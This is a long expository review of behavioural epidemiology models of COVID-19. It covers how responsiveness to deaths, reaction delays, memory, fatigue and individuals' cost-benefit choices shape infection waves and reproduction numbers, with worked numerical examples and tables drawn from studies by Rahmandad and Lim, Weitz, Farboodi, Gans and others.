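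Mobile phone data provide a more independent test. For the 180 days to 2 December 2020, Rahmandad and Lim compared reported deaths with Google's data on how often people visited workplaces, shops and places of recreation. Countries with more deaths had larger falls in visits, with a correlation of −0.52 for workplaces and −0.25 for shops and recreation. This is evidence that countries with more deaths did not have a more normal life. The correlations don't show what any one country would have gained by reacting sooner, because a country with a high R0 needs a larger cut in transmission and also has more deaths at a given responsiveness.

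The good fit of their model is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model predicts each day's cases from those of the previous ten days. It accounts for 94% of the variation in daily cases with the response and 91% without it, though the response reduces the average error from 18% to 13%. Countries also weren't in a true steady state, partly because people became less responsive. Rt averaged 1.10 over the last 180 days in the median country. With the model's infectious period of ten days, steady growth at that rate would have increased infections sixfold. In May 2020, one daily death per million cut contacts to 30% of normal in the median country, but by December it cut them only to 78%.

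To test the argument, Lim and colleagues estimated the responsiveness of 136 countries from data for May 2020 to March 2021 and used it to predict deaths over the following six months. Across the 119 countries with a reliable estimate, the correlation between the logarithms of responsiveness and later deaths was −0.63. In a smaller sample of 46 countries, an increase of one standard deviation in responsiveness was associated with a 65% lower death rate (95% confidence interval 18% to 85%). This estimate controls for age, income, hospital beds, the initial reproduction number and the strictness of government policy, none of which was a significant predictor. They estimate that if every country had been as responsive as the top tenth, almost 90% of COVID-19 deaths in the first two years could have been avoided.

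Predicting deaths outside the estimation period is a much better test than fitting past data, but undercounting of deaths could also produce the correlation. If a country records only one in ten of its COVID-19 deaths and people there react to the true danger, they will seem to be responding to very few deaths, and the model will overestimate their responsiveness tenfold. The country will probably keep undercounting over the next six months, so its responsiveness will seem to explain why it recorded so few deaths. Lim and colleagues limited this problem in the smaller sample by dropping countries where excess deaths were more than double the official COVID-19 toll, and they got similar results with independent estimates of the true number of deaths.

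The absolute level of responsiveness is much less certain. Lim and colleagues found that 0.09 daily deaths per million were enough to halve transmission in the median country. Rahmandad and Lim's median estimate for December 2020 implies about 2.7, thirty times as many. The studies cover different dates and use different curves and delays, so it's unclear how much of the gap reflects real differences in behaviour. In a sample of 36 countries, Lim and colleagues found that two survey measures of national culture, the acceptance of uncertainty and of unequal power, accounted for about 28% of the variation in responsiveness between countries.

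### Where the argument breaks down

The argument compares countries already in quasi-equilibrium, so it leaves out the harm done before they reach it. The comparisons of deaths with mobility begin in June 2020. Lim and colleagues exclude the first four months of that year when estimating responsiveness, to separate the first wave from the longer-term pattern. Deaths in a first wave depend on how quickly people react as well as how strongly. People may also have to cut contacts by more than the steady level requires. In the early estimates that Cochrane used for his calibration, R0 was 5 and distancing had brought the reproduction number down to 0.5. That is a 90% cut in transmission, when an 80% cut would have stopped infections from growing.

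Moving from a high level of deaths to a low one similarly requires a temporary extra cut in transmission. Suppose a country with an R0 of 2.5, almost no immunity and 6.6 daily deaths per million wants to reduce them to 0.66. If it holds Rt at 0.8, deaths fall by 4% a day and reach the new level in about 58 days. During that time it has to cut transmission by 68% instead of 60%. It can then return to a 60% cut and keep deaths at a tenth of their previous level. This supports Rahmandad and Lim's argument if restrictions last much longer than eight weeks. They also point out that in simulations by Ferguson and colleagues, the number of cases that triggered a new lockdown affected total deaths but hardly changed the time spent in lockdown.

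The duration of restrictions is a bigger problem. Two countries need the same cut in contacts only while they have the same level of immunity, and the country with more infections becomes immune faster. The earlier example, extended to a full year at the steady level, shows the size of the effect:

| Daily deaths per million that halve transmission | Deaths per million in a year | Share infected after a year | Required cut in transmission after a year |
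|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,800 | 36% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 240 | 5% | 58% |

If transmission depends on the square of activity, the less responsive country can operate at 79% of normal activity by the end of the year, compared with 65% for the more responsive one. So there is a trade-off, because the less responsive country also has about 1,560 more deaths per million. Rahmandad and Lim assume that the susceptible share differs little between countries. This was reasonable for most of them in 2020, but it is less reasonable at 17 deaths per million a day, when a fatality rate of 0.5% implies that about 10% of the population catches the disease every month.

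If a vaccine arrives after a year, the more responsive country saves most of those lives permanently. If no vaccine arrives and immunity lasts, both countries eventually have to pass the herd immunity threshold of 60%, with at least 3,000 deaths per million. The less responsive country takes more than two years to reach 55% immunity, and the more responsive one takes more than twenty. Cochrane noted that in his model the plateau lasts for "years and years" before herd immunity ends it. Few societies would keep up a 60% cut in transmission for that long, and if people tire of it, the steady level of deaths rises. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) has a model with fatigue and continuing births, in which the long-run level of infection depends on behaviour only through the ratio of how fast people tire to how fast they respond.

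Equal cuts in transmission can also have different economic costs. Rahmandad and Lim didn't measure economic losses, but they note that some ways of reducing transmission disrupt normal life less than others. *R < 1 as an Economic Constraint* (2025) develops this idea by treating the need to keep the reproduction number at or below one as a budget. Schools create much more value than bars for the same risk of infection, so closing bars first costs less. Good masks, rapid tests and better ventilation allow more activity within the same budget. If such measures cut transmission by 20% at any level of activity, a country with an R0 of 2.5 has to reduce activity by 29% instead of 37%. Countries with the same Rt and the same number of deaths can therefore lose very different amounts of income.

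Elimination changes the comparison most. In the formula, as people become extremely responsive, the steady level of deaths approaches zero but the required cut in transmission stays at 60%. In reality, infections can reach exactly zero, and people can then return to normal contacts for as long as the country keeps infected travellers out or catches new outbreaks early. That country would have fewer deaths and more normal lives than one with a low but steady level of infections, although it has to pay for border controls. Rahmandad and Lim suggest that even without elimination, low case numbers make it practical to trace contacts and isolate infected people, which lowers transmission without asking everyone else to stay at home.

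## Delays, memory and fatigue

If transmission depends on today's deaths, infections rise once and then fall slowly. But today's deaths come from infections two or three weeks ago, and people need time to hear about them and change their plans. Some people stay cautious long after deaths have fallen, and others tire of precautions while deaths are still high. Delays, lasting caution and fatigue can turn the slow decline into repeated waves, a quick fall or a renewed rise.

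### One wave, step by step

In the earlier example, R0 is 2.5, people are infectious for five days on average, and every 5 additional daily deaths per million halve transmission. Suppose people now respond to the number of deaths from a week earlier. The table shows a simulation starting on the day deaths reach one per million.

| Day | Daily deaths per million | Deaths that people are reacting to | Rt |
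|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 16 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 21 | 7.8 | 16 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 37 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 45 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

By day 7, deaths have reached the level that would hold infections steady if people reacted at once. But people are still reacting to the one death per million of a week earlier, so each case infects more than two others. Infections keep growing until day 14, when people react to the deaths of day 7. Deaths are then about 16 per million a day, compared with a peak of 6.3 without the delay.

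After the peak, the delay makes people too cautious. Deaths have halved by day 21, but people are still reacting to the peak and have cut transmission by almost 90%. Deaths therefore drop well below the steady level. People then respond to the low numbers by going out again, Rt rises above one, and a second wave peaks on day 45. It is smaller than the first because people are still somewhat cautious when it starts, so Rt never gets back above 1.5.

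If people respond only to deaths, their response will usually lag infections by more than a week. With a two-week lag, infections growing at a continuous rate of 30% a day would multiply 67-fold before people responded, so immunity would play a large part in ending the first wave. Cases, hospital admissions and news from abroad reach people sooner, which is probably one reason why many first waves of COVID-19 peaked long before immunity could have had that effect.

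### How long a delay produces waves

A short calculation shows when a delay matters. Let x be the proportional gap between deaths and their steady level, and τ the delay in days. When the gap is small, the exponential response function gives:

dx/dt = −γ·ln(R0·S)·x(t − τ)

By a standard result for equations of this form, the path of deaths depends on the product γ·ln(R0·S)·τ. If the product is below 1/e (about 0.37), deaths settle smoothly at the steady level. If it is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), they settle after a series of shrinking waves. If it is above π/2, the waves don't die out while S stays constant. In the example, γ·ln(R0·S) is 0.183 per day at the start, so waves appear if the delay is longer than 2 days and persist if it is longer than 8.6 days. Once 40% of people are immune, waves persist only if the delay is longer than 19 days.

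With the exponential curve, responsiveness does not appear in the formula, so a more responsive population is just as prone to waves as a less responsive one. A steeper response can make waves more likely with other curves.

Actual delays also vary from person to person, which spreads out the response and weakens the waves. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modelled a varying delay by adding a hospital stay before death to an SEIR model. In their model, transmission halves when deaths reach a critical level, usually set at 50 a day in a population of 10 million. Deaths oscillate around their steady level when the average hospital stay is 7 days, and the oscillations become larger as the average rises to 28 days.

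Without the hospital stage, deaths stay on a long plateau after the peak, as in the earlier example. The steady level of deaths is the critical level times (R0 − 1)^(1/k), where k measures how sharply people react around the critical level. With an R0 of 3, the steady level is 100 deaths a day when k is 1, 71 when k is 2 and 59 when k is 4.

### Remembering past deaths

People may also react to how many have died since the epidemic began. Weitz and colleagues call this long-term awareness, and they add it to the response to current deaths:

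β = β0 / [1 + (d/dc)^k + (D/Dc)^k]

Here d is daily deaths, D is total deaths so far, and dc and Dc are the critical levels for each. Total deaths never fall, so the caution they cause never fades. In simulations, deaths drop rapidly after the peak instead of settling on a plateau.

For example, suppose that R0 is 3, k is 2, Dc is 5,000 deaths in a population of 10 million, and 1% of infected people die. After about 6,700 deaths, memory alone holds Rt at one or below. By then only about 7% of people have caught the disease, far below the herd immunity threshold of 67%. Memory can therefore produce the steep falls that a response to current deaths can't explain, but infections can grow again if people's caution fades while most of them are still susceptible.

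### Caution that changes gradually

In the models so far, contacts depend directly on current, past or total deaths. People may instead adjust their habits gradually, becoming more careful while infections are high and less careful while they are low. This also produces waves, even if people know the current number of infections, because their habits lag behind it.

*Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2021) simulates 10 million people, each with their own chance of being exposed to infection at each time step. This chance falls in proportion to the share of people infected. It rises by a random amount whenever someone is exposed and escapes infection, but never above that person's normal level, which varies widely across the population. The simulation produces one wave or many, depending on how fast the chance of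 exposure rises back. One set of values produces three waves, and when the chance rises back four times as fast, there are nine.

They explain the waves with a simpler model that tracks only the average level of exposure. Exposure falls when the infected share is above a critical value, which is about 1% in their example, and rises when it is below. Each wave has four turning points:

1. The infected share passes 1%, and people start to reduce their exposure.
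2. Rt falls below one, so infections peak, but the infected share is still above 1% and people keep becoming more careful.
3. The infected share falls below 1%, and people start to relax.
4. Rt rises above one again, and infections start to grow.

Without immunity and the upper limit on exposure, these equations are the predator–prey equations of ecology, whose cycles repeat without shrinking. In the full model, the waves get smaller and Rt moves closer to one with each wave. Manrubia and Zanette acknowledge that the final Rt in the simpler model is generally not one, because the epidemic runs short of susceptible people and dies out with Rt below one. They expect the final Rt to be closer to one when there are more waves.

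In the full simulation, the average of Rt over the whole epidemic also approaches one as waves become more numerous. This is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because infections can't grow or shrink forever, so the average over a long enough period must be close to one whatever people do. If infections change a hundredfold over a year and γ is 0.2, average Rt differs from one by only about 0.06. The shrinking swings in Rt are better evidence, because a constant transmission rate does not produce them.

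### A three-parameter rule fitted to US states

Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2023), in *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, also assume that people control how fast their contacts change. They compare this to a driver who presses the accelerator or brake instead of choosing a speed directly. Let C(t) be reported cases in week t, and G(t) the factor by which cases grow from that week to the next. Each week, people's reactions multiply G by a number ρ(t), given by:

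log ρ(t) = θ1·log C(t) + θ2·[log C(t) − log C(t−1) − log G(0)] + θ3

The first term is called proportional because the reaction depends on the current level of cases, and the second is called derivative because it depends on how fast cases are changing. Engineers use both in machine controllers. The estimated θ1 and θ2 are negative, so people cut contacts faster when cases are high or rising quickly. The constant θ3 represents a tendency to add or drop contacts regardless of the number of cases. The initial growth factor, G(0), is set at 2.5.

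This model is stable only if people react to both the level and the growth of cases. If they reacted only to the level, each wave would be larger than the last. A moderate reaction to growth shrinks the waves, but a very strong one brings them back, because people are reacting to last week's growth.

Jadbabaie and colleagues estimated the three parameters from the first 30 weeks of US case counts, then held them fixed. Their one-week-ahead forecasts explained 94.9% of the variation in later cases, compared with 94.2% for an ensemble of at least 30 models used by the CDC. *Current Implicit Policies May Not Eradicate COVID-19* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the rule beat the ensemble in 32 states. An SEIR model with fixed parameters did worse in every state than predicting the average number of cases.

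As with Rahmandad and Lim's model, most of this accuracy comes from knowing recent cases. The comparison with the ensemble also favours the rule, because recent case counts are often too low when forecasters first see them. Parameters estimated for Vermont gave very poor predictions for Pennsylvania, so the rule has to be fitted separately to each state. A more demanding check is to compare the long-run level of cases implied by each state's parameters with the state's actual average weekly cases per person. The correlation between the two was 0.56.

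That long-run level is never zero. If cases are steady and people are no longer changing their contacts, the rule gives:

log C = (θ2·log G(0) − θ3)/θ1

The right side is finite, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. As cases become very rare, the proportional term makes people add contacts faster and faster, until cases grow again. Jadbabaie and colleagues conclude that the policies in use could not eradicate COVID-19. However, the data determine only how high the steady level is, so the formula would give this answer for any data, including data from a country that had eliminated the virus.

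They propose a third reaction, to the running sum of log C since the start of the epidemic. Engineers call this an integral term, and it resembles long-term awareness. They say it would drive weekly cases to zero, though the sum actually stops changing at one case a week, where log C is zero. They found no state or country where this term was significantly different from zero. This is evidence against a lasting memory of past infections, but the sum of logarithms is only a rough measure of what people remember.

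### Fatigue

Weitz and colleagues looked for signs of awareness in Google mobility data from 17 US states in the spring of 2020. If people responded only to current deaths, mobility should have been lowest when deaths peaked. With long-term awareness, it should have stayed low afterwards. In most of the states, mobility started to rise before deaths peaked. Washington was the clearest exception.

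They suggest that people were tired of distancing, and add fatigue to the model that grows with total deaths and gradually returns mobility to normal. With fatigue alone, deaths climb almost as high as if nobody had reacted, until herd immunity stops the rise. The model matches the pattern in the states only if each contact also becomes safer as deaths accumulate, for example because people wear masks. In the earlier formula β = c × p, contacts c recover while the chance of infection p stays low. Fatigue isn't the only possible explanation, since people who watched cases or hospital admissions would also have relaxed before deaths peaked.

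Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman (2021), in *Behavioral dynamics of COVID‐19*, estimated the effect of fatigue for 92 countries, using a model that also includes testing, hospital capacity and the weather. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Behavioral dynamics of COVID-19*, perceived danger rises and falls at different speeds, estimated for each country, so people can become alarmed quickly and calm down slowly. Their contacts fall as perceived danger rises, down to a minimum that averages 8% of normal. Fatigue, whose strength also varies between countries, depends on average contacts over roughly the past 100 days, so people who have stayed at home for months react less to the same danger.

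They estimated that without fatigue there would have been 47% fewer infections by 22 December 2020. They also projected that a modest increase in responsiveness would cut cases and deaths by about 14% by June 2021, a larger reduction than from vaccinating half the population by then. They inferred fatigue from cases and deaths without directly measuring motivation, so their estimate may include other reasons for a weaker response, such as governments lifting orders or people learning which activities were safe.

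Behavioural studies give mixed evidence of pandemic fatigue. Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022), in *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, used data on movement and time spent at home in Italian regions between November 2020 and May 2021, and linked fatigue to the stricter tiers. However, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, which surveyed 20,475 people in the Netherlands between December 2020 and March 2022, found that adherence to five precautions was mostly stable, while support for the measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic. The Dutch survey began nine months after the first lockdown, so it can't rule out earlier fatigue. It also asked about habits such as wearing masks on public transport, which may be easier to keep up than staying at home.

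If a disease never goes away, fatigue raises the level at which infections settle but doesn't change whether the disease can spread. In *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, births keep adding susceptible people, and worried people withdraw from contact until they feel safe enough to return. With the model's standard values, 1.6% of people are infected in the long run, compared with 5.8% if nobody reacts, and prevalence moves back towards 5.8% as fatigue increases. R0 is β/(γ + μ), where μ is the birth and death rate. Fatigue doesn't affect R0 because nobody is worried when the disease first arrives. A constant source of information about the disease would change this result, because people would be cautious even before it arrived. With enough caution of this kind, the disease could not spread.

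The paper also proves that infections always settle down after a small disturbance if awareness depends only on prevalence and changes transmission immediately. Waves that never die out need a lag, which in this model comes from the time people take to return to normal contacts. Even then they are rare, appearing in only 0.034% of randomly chosen parameter sets that allow the disease to persist. Births alone produce temporary waves, but awareness lengthens the time between them from about 76 to 105 days and makes them fade more slowly.

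The long-run prevalence figures depend on an unrealistic assumption that 2% of the population is replaced every day. With human birth rates and fatigue that sets in over weeks or months, awareness would hardly affect the long-run level of infection. The paper suggests treating the replacement rate as the rate at which people lose immunity, but immunity would then last only 50 days on average, which is also short.

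## How individuals weigh infection risk against activity

If doctors find a treatment that halves the death rate, people will probably respond differently to the same number of infections, and a response function fitted to earlier data can't predict how. Many economists therefore start with the individual's decision. They assume that people weigh the value of going out against its risk and choose the amount of activity that suits them best at the current prevalence.

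This approach began with research on AIDS. As McAdams, Song and Zou recount in *Equilibrium Social Activity during an Epidemic* (2022), Tomas Philipson and Richard Posner (1993) described an epidemic in which people don't know whether they are infected, and the disease spreads only if both partners agree to an encounter. In 1996 Philipson and Pierre-Yves Geoffard analysed a disease from which nobody recovers, assuming that people know whether they are infected and look ahead. In the same year Michael Kremer pointed out that when cautious people stop looking for partners, a larger share of those still looking are infected, so each encounter becomes riskier. Timothy Reluga in 2010 and Eli Fenichel and colleagues in 2011 applied similar reasoning to the SIR model. COVID-19 then prompted dozens more versions.

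### The choice rule

Let x be a susceptible person's activity, where 1 is normal and 0 is complete isolation. A day of activity has a value u(x), which is highest at x = 1 and covers everything people get from going out, including pay. If infected people carry on as normal, the person's chance of infection that day is βxI. Let L be the loss from catching the disease, in the same units as u. The person then chooses x to maximise:

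u(x) − βxI·L

The best choice is the point where slightly more activity would add as much value as expected harm:

u′(x) = βI·L

Each person chooses the level of activity at which its marginal value equals the infection risk per unit of activity multiplied by the loss from infection. They take prevalence as given, because one person's choice hardly affects it. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium when each person's choice is best for them given everyone else's choices.

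Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, use a convenient value function, u(x) = ln x − x + 1. It equals zero at normal activity and falls without limit as x approaches zero, so nobody isolates completely. Its slope is 1/x − 1, and the choice rule becomes:

x = 1/(1 + βI·L)

This is Capasso and Serio's response function with βL in place of the responsiveness b. The responsiveness now depends on how infectious the disease is (β) and how much people lose by catching it (L), so it is no longer a free parameter.

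In the earlier example, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, setting L to 300 makes chosen activity 1/(1 + 150·I). When 0.1% of people are infected, activity is 87% of normal and Rt is 2.2. When 1% are infected, activity falls to 40% and Rt is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so infections hold steady as long as nearly everyone is still susceptible. When 2% are infected, activity is 25% and Rt is 0.6.

In Farboodi and colleagues' calibration, one unit of utility is worth about $123, or a day's average consumption in the United States, so a loss of 300 is about ten months' consumption. They get 197 for COVID-19 by multiplying a fatality rate of 0.62% by a value of $3.9 million for preventing one death, then converting the result to units of utility. Dasaratha (2022), in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses*, reports that estimates in macroeconomic models range from just over three months' consumption to a year's.

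The steady level of prevalence is now (R0·S − 1)/(βL), so doubling the loss L, like doubling responsiveness, halves prevalence without changing activity. The daily harm is also the same whether L is 300 or 600. Each person loses 0.32 units a day by going out less and expects to lose another 0.6 from infection. The expected loss from infection doesn't change because when the disease is twice as bad, half as many people are infected.

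### Holding the susceptible share fixed

The choice rule is harder to apply when people look ahead. The loss from infection then depends on the future course of the epidemic, which depends on everyone's future choices, while the susceptible share, S, keeps shrinking. Gans notes that most researchers have therefore resorted to simulations. He proposes holding S fixed as a shortcut. Prevalence can then settle at a constant level, where the total activity of susceptible people equals 1/R0 and the reproduction number is exactly one. The balance is stable because people go out more when prevalence is below that level and less when it is above. Gans offers this stable balance as an explanation for why reproduction numbers stayed near one in many regions in 2020.

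Gans admits that the shortcut is inconsistent with the SIR model. If infected people recover and become immune, new infections must replace them to keep prevalence constant, and every new infection reduces the number of susceptible people, S. He calls his own logic "cargo cultish" because he chose the assumption partly for producing the pattern he wanted. The assumption would be natural for a disease that leaves no immunity, because people who recover immediately become susceptible again.

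The approximation's error is small in the worked case. At a prevalence of 1%, the susceptible share falls by 0.2 percentage points a day. If L stays at 300, solving the equations exactly gives a constant Rt of 1 − 1/(γL), or 0.983. Prevalence peaks at just under 1% and then falls by a third of one percent a day, so it takes about seven months to halve. The approximation is worse for milder diseases. With a loss of 50 days' consumption, the formula gives an Rt of 0.9.

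Gans found one model, in Toxvaerd's *Equilibrium Social Distancing* (2020), in which the reproduction number is exactly one without the shortcut. Distancing begins when prevalence reaches a critical level that depends on people's preferences, and it ends at herd immunity. Everyone is identical, and each unit of activity is worth the same as the last. If that value is 1.5 and the loss is again 300, people go out as normal when prevalence is below 1% and stay at home when it is above. At exactly 1% they don't mind either way, and the share who go out settles at 1/(R0·S), which is 40% at first and 50% once a fifth of the population is immune. Prevalence then stays flat, which Gans describes as a "pancaked" curve, while S falls by 0.2 percentage points a day. After about 300 days the epidemic reaches the herd immunity threshold, everyone returns to normal and infections die out.

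The result requires people to be identical. If some stay at home once prevalence passes 0.5% and others only at 2%, total activity falls gradually as infections rise, as it does under the logarithmic rule. The proof for people who look ahead also has a gap. In *Epidemics with Behavior*, Christoph Carnehl, Satoshi Fukuda and Nenad Kos point out that Toxvaerd derived conditions that an equilibrium must satisfy but did not prove that his path is an equilibrium. The example avoids this problem by fixing the loss at 300.

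### How the future changes today's caution

For someone who looks ahead, the loss from infection is the difference between the prospects of a susceptible person and those of a newly infected one. People take more care when this difference grows and less when it shrinks. A vaccine that will arrive soon improves the prospects of susceptible people, who may never catch the disease if they avoid it until then, so it can reduce current infections. A better treatment improves the prospects of infected people, so it can increase current infections.

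People who expect to catch the disease eventually have less reason to avoid it today. Suppose someone who escapes infection today still has a 60% chance of catching the disease later. Avoiding it now reduces the expected loss by only 40%, or 120 instead of 300. At a prevalence of 1%, this person keeps up 63% of normal activity instead of 40%. If everyone reasons this way, prevalence settles at 2.5%. Callum Jones, Thomas Philippon and Venky Venkateswaran call this effect fatalism. Gans adds a related result by Łukasz Rachel, that people are more cautious late in an epidemic than early on at the same prevalence, because they have a better chance of escaping infection altogether. News of a vaccine can end fatalism abruptly. If the chance of later infection falls from 60% to almost nothing, activity drops back to 40% before anyone is vaccinated.

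With a treatment that halves the loss from an infection, from 300 to 150, prevalence in the worked case settles at 2% instead of 1%. Gans writes that a treatment raises both activity and infections, but his steady-state condition fixes activity at 1/R0, so any rise in activity must be temporary. About 61% of the population catches the disease either way, but the treatment still helps a great deal because each case is half as bad and people need to keep their distance for about half as long.

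*Understanding Nash epidemics* (2025) calculates exactly how much people socially distance at each point in an epidemic that ends in herd immunity, assuming everyone looks ahead and responds to everyone else. Most other results for people who behave this way still come from simulations.

### When people don't know they are infected

So far, infected people have carried on as normal, because someone who has already caught the disease has nothing more to fear from it. This is a poor description of COVID-19, which many people passed on before they had symptoms or without ever having any. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, people know when they have recovered but can't tell whether they are susceptible or infected. Both groups therefore choose the same activity, A, and transmission falls with its square, as in Atkeson and colleagues' model:

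Rt = R0·A²·S

With the numbers of the worked case, prevalence levels off at about 0.6%, with activity at 63% of normal.

Farboodi and colleagues calibrated their model to the United States from 13 March 2020, with an R0 of 3.1, an infectious period of a week and a cure that arrives after 18 months on average. If nobody responded, prevalence would peak at over 31%. With private caution alone, it peaks at 2.6% after about 50 days. People barely react until about 0.1% of the population is infected, then quickly cut their activity by up to 40%. Rt falls below one at the peak but never below 0.935. They found the same pattern when they changed the value function, the loss from infection, the infectious period and the expected wait for a cure.

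Farboodi and colleagues calculate what self-interested people would do if they had complete knowledge of the epidemic. Their calculation implies 564,000 American deaths by 1 July 2020, compared with 1,925,000 if nobody had responded and an actual count of 129,000. They attribute the gap between 564,000 and 129,000 to altruism and government orders together, though errors in the calibration could account for part of it.

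### Safer contact and riskier behaviour

Masks, tests and ventilation lower the risk of each contact, which gives people a reason to have more contacts. Whether this rebound cancels the benefit depends largely on the shape of the value function.

Carnehl and his co-authors assume that distancing has a quadratic cost, (c/2)(1 − x)², so that each further cut in activity hurts more than the last. The choice rule then gives x = 1 − βI·L/c, and activity falls in a straight line as β rises. They define a behavioural reproduction number, which is the ordinary one multiplied by the activity that people choose at the start of the outbreak:

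(β/γ)·S·(1 − βI·L/c)

Here S and I take their initial values. As β rises, the first factor grows in proportion but the bracket shrinks, so the product rises and then falls (it is concave in β). Infections therefore grow only if the transmission rate is neither too low nor too high. With γ = 0.2, L = 300 and c = 2.5, an outbreak that begins with 1% of people infected grows only if β is between roughly a third and a half. Above that range, fear of infection would make people cut their activity enough to stop the outbreak at once. Few outbreaks start with 1% infected, however, and if the initial share is 0.1%, the range is about 0.2 to 8. A β of 8 corresponds to an R0 of 40, so in practice the upper limit rarely matters for a new disease.

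A similar effect on the peak matters more. The table shows the prevalence at which infections level off while nearly everyone is susceptible, with γ = 0.2 and L = 300. For the quadratic cost, c is again 2.5, so the two columns match at an R0 of 2.5.

| R0 | Activity needed to hold Rt at one | Prevalence with logarithmic value | Prevalence with quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 0.33% | 0.67% |
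| 2.5 | 40% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 20% | 1.33% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.50% | 0.38% |

Masks that cut R0 from 5 to 2.5 would raise prevalence by half under the quadratic cost but lower it by a quarter under the logarithmic value. The difference comes from how people value their last remaining contacts. Under the quadratic cost, the last bit of activity is worth only c, so people give it up if the risk is high enough. Under the logarithmic value, remaining activity becomes more valuable as people cut back, so people near the bottom of the table have little left that they are willing to cut. The logarithmic value seems more realistic for a long epidemic, since some contacts are unavoidable.

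Even with the quadratic cost, Carnehl and his co-authors prove that a lower transmission rate always reduces the total number of people who catch the disease, although it can raise the peak. A policy that makes distancing less costly, such as closing bars, which leaves fewer reasons to go out, always lowers both. They therefore recommend that modellers represent mask mandates and closures differently, although the two look the same in a model where people don't choose their behaviour. They also cite evidence that mask mandates reduced cases and deaths in the United States in 2020, so the higher peak that is possible in theory does not describe what happened there.

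Dasaratha models people who have a quadratic value function and can't tell whether they are infected. He found that when infection risk is high enough to push activity below half its normal level, the rebound is so strong that a small fall in the transmission rate increases new infections. Under the same condition, a small fall in the loss from infection increases the total harm from infections. At the peak, activity is 1/√(R0·S), so the condition holds there only if R0·S is above 4. In his simulations, it never holds with an R0 of 2.5, close to estimates for the original strain of COVID-19, but it holds near and after the peak with an R0 of 7, an estimate for the Delta variant. Relying on masks alone is therefore safest when prevalence is low.

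Infection also harms some people more than others. Dasaratha shows that older people may withdraw completely near the peak because younger people are still going out. They return only when prevalence among the young is lower than when they left, because after months at home they are almost certainly still susceptible.

Testing affects activity in two ways if infected people have to isolate. It encourages activity by lowering the risk of meeting someone infectious, but discourages it by making infection more unpleasant, because a positive test means confinement. Gans finds that the discouraging effect may be larger when the authorities catch few cases, and that the encouraging effect is always larger when they catch nearly all of them. Masks have only the encouraging effect because they don't confine anyone. In the worked case, if tests took half of infected people out of circulation and people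 didn't mind isolation, activity would double to 80% of normal and prevalence would still fall from 1% to 0.33%. Gans cautions against treating extra activity as a failure, because these measures are meant to make activity safer.

Taking one precaution can reduce the incentive to take another. Avery, Chen and McAdams (2022) find that subsidising vaccination lowers the long-run level of infection, but subsidising social distancing can raise it, because people who keep their distance have less reason to get vaccinated.

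### Expectations about other people and about the disease

Many activities, such as working in an office, are worth more when others take part, though some, such as using a gym, are not. McAdams and colleagues add this to a model that includes a disease from which nobody recovers, deaths from other causes, and births. If the value of activity doesn't depend on other people, the epidemic has one possible path, which reaches a steady state. If it does, and the disease is severe enough, the epidemic has many possible paths, because people go out when they expect others to and stay in when they don't. On some of these paths activity rises and falls forever.

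The possible paths can differ greatly. In one numerical example, about 90% of people are infected in the steady state, but other paths lead to only about 20% in the long run. People are also better off on some of the paths that never settle. The example assumes that infection is lifelong, so its figures don't carry over to COVID-19. More generally, when the value of activity depends on how active others are, preferences and biology alone may not determine a single path for Rt. Dasaratha's version for a disease with recovery has a unique equilibrium, but there too the social value of activity amplifies people's responses to risk.

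People may also misjudge the disease itself. *The social value of information in times of epidemics* (Marlats, Ménager and Baril-Tremblay, 2026) models people who don't know how widespread an epidemic is, or whether they would have symptoms if they caught it. They learn only from whether they have fallen ill. In one simulation, the epidemic is either mild or severe, depending only on how many people are infected at the start. If people know that it is mild, prevalence falls from the first day. If they instead think there is a 75% chance that it is severe, they isolate more at first and prevalence falls faster. But they also expect herd immunity sooner, so they relax from around day 70, while too many people are still susceptible, and a second wave follows. This second wave does not require fatigue or a delayed response.

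Marlats and colleagues also compare a government that always reveals the truth with one that never does. On average, people are better off when the government reveals the truth, whatever they believed beforehand. But if a vaccine arrives after 100 days, secrecy leads to slightly fewer deaths on average, because fear of a severe epidemic keeps people at home until then. These results come from one set of parameters with only two possible epidemics, and they assume that people draw correct inferences from what they see and don't lose trust in a government that hides information.

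### Whether private caution is too low or too high

People who weigh only their own risk ignore the harm they do by infecting others, which economists call an externality. Farboodi and colleagues measure it by comparing private choices with those of a planner who wants the best outcome for everyone. The planner counts the infection risk from each extra outing twice, because going out more raises other people's chances of a risky meeting as well as one's own. The planner also accounts for the further infections that each new case causes, whereas individuals count only their own illness.

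In the calibrated model, the planner imposes distancing on the first day, when private individuals would see almost no danger. Prevalence peaks nearly a year later at 0.07%, and Rt never falls below 0.996. The expected costs per person are:

| | Illness and death | Reduced activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | $21,223 | $0 | $21,223 |
| Private caution only | $11,374 | $1,277 | $12,652 |
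| Planner's choice | $860 | $7,227 | $8,087 |
| Holding Rt below one until a cure | $78 | $8,334 | $8,412 |

Private caution removes about 40% of the cost of an uncontrolled epidemic, and the best policy removes about 60%. People who care about infecting others would choose a level of caution in between. The policy's advantage over private caution depends on a cure, because delay saves lives only if something arrives to end the epidemic. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that if no cure ever comes, about as many people die under the policy as under private caution, and much more activity is lost.

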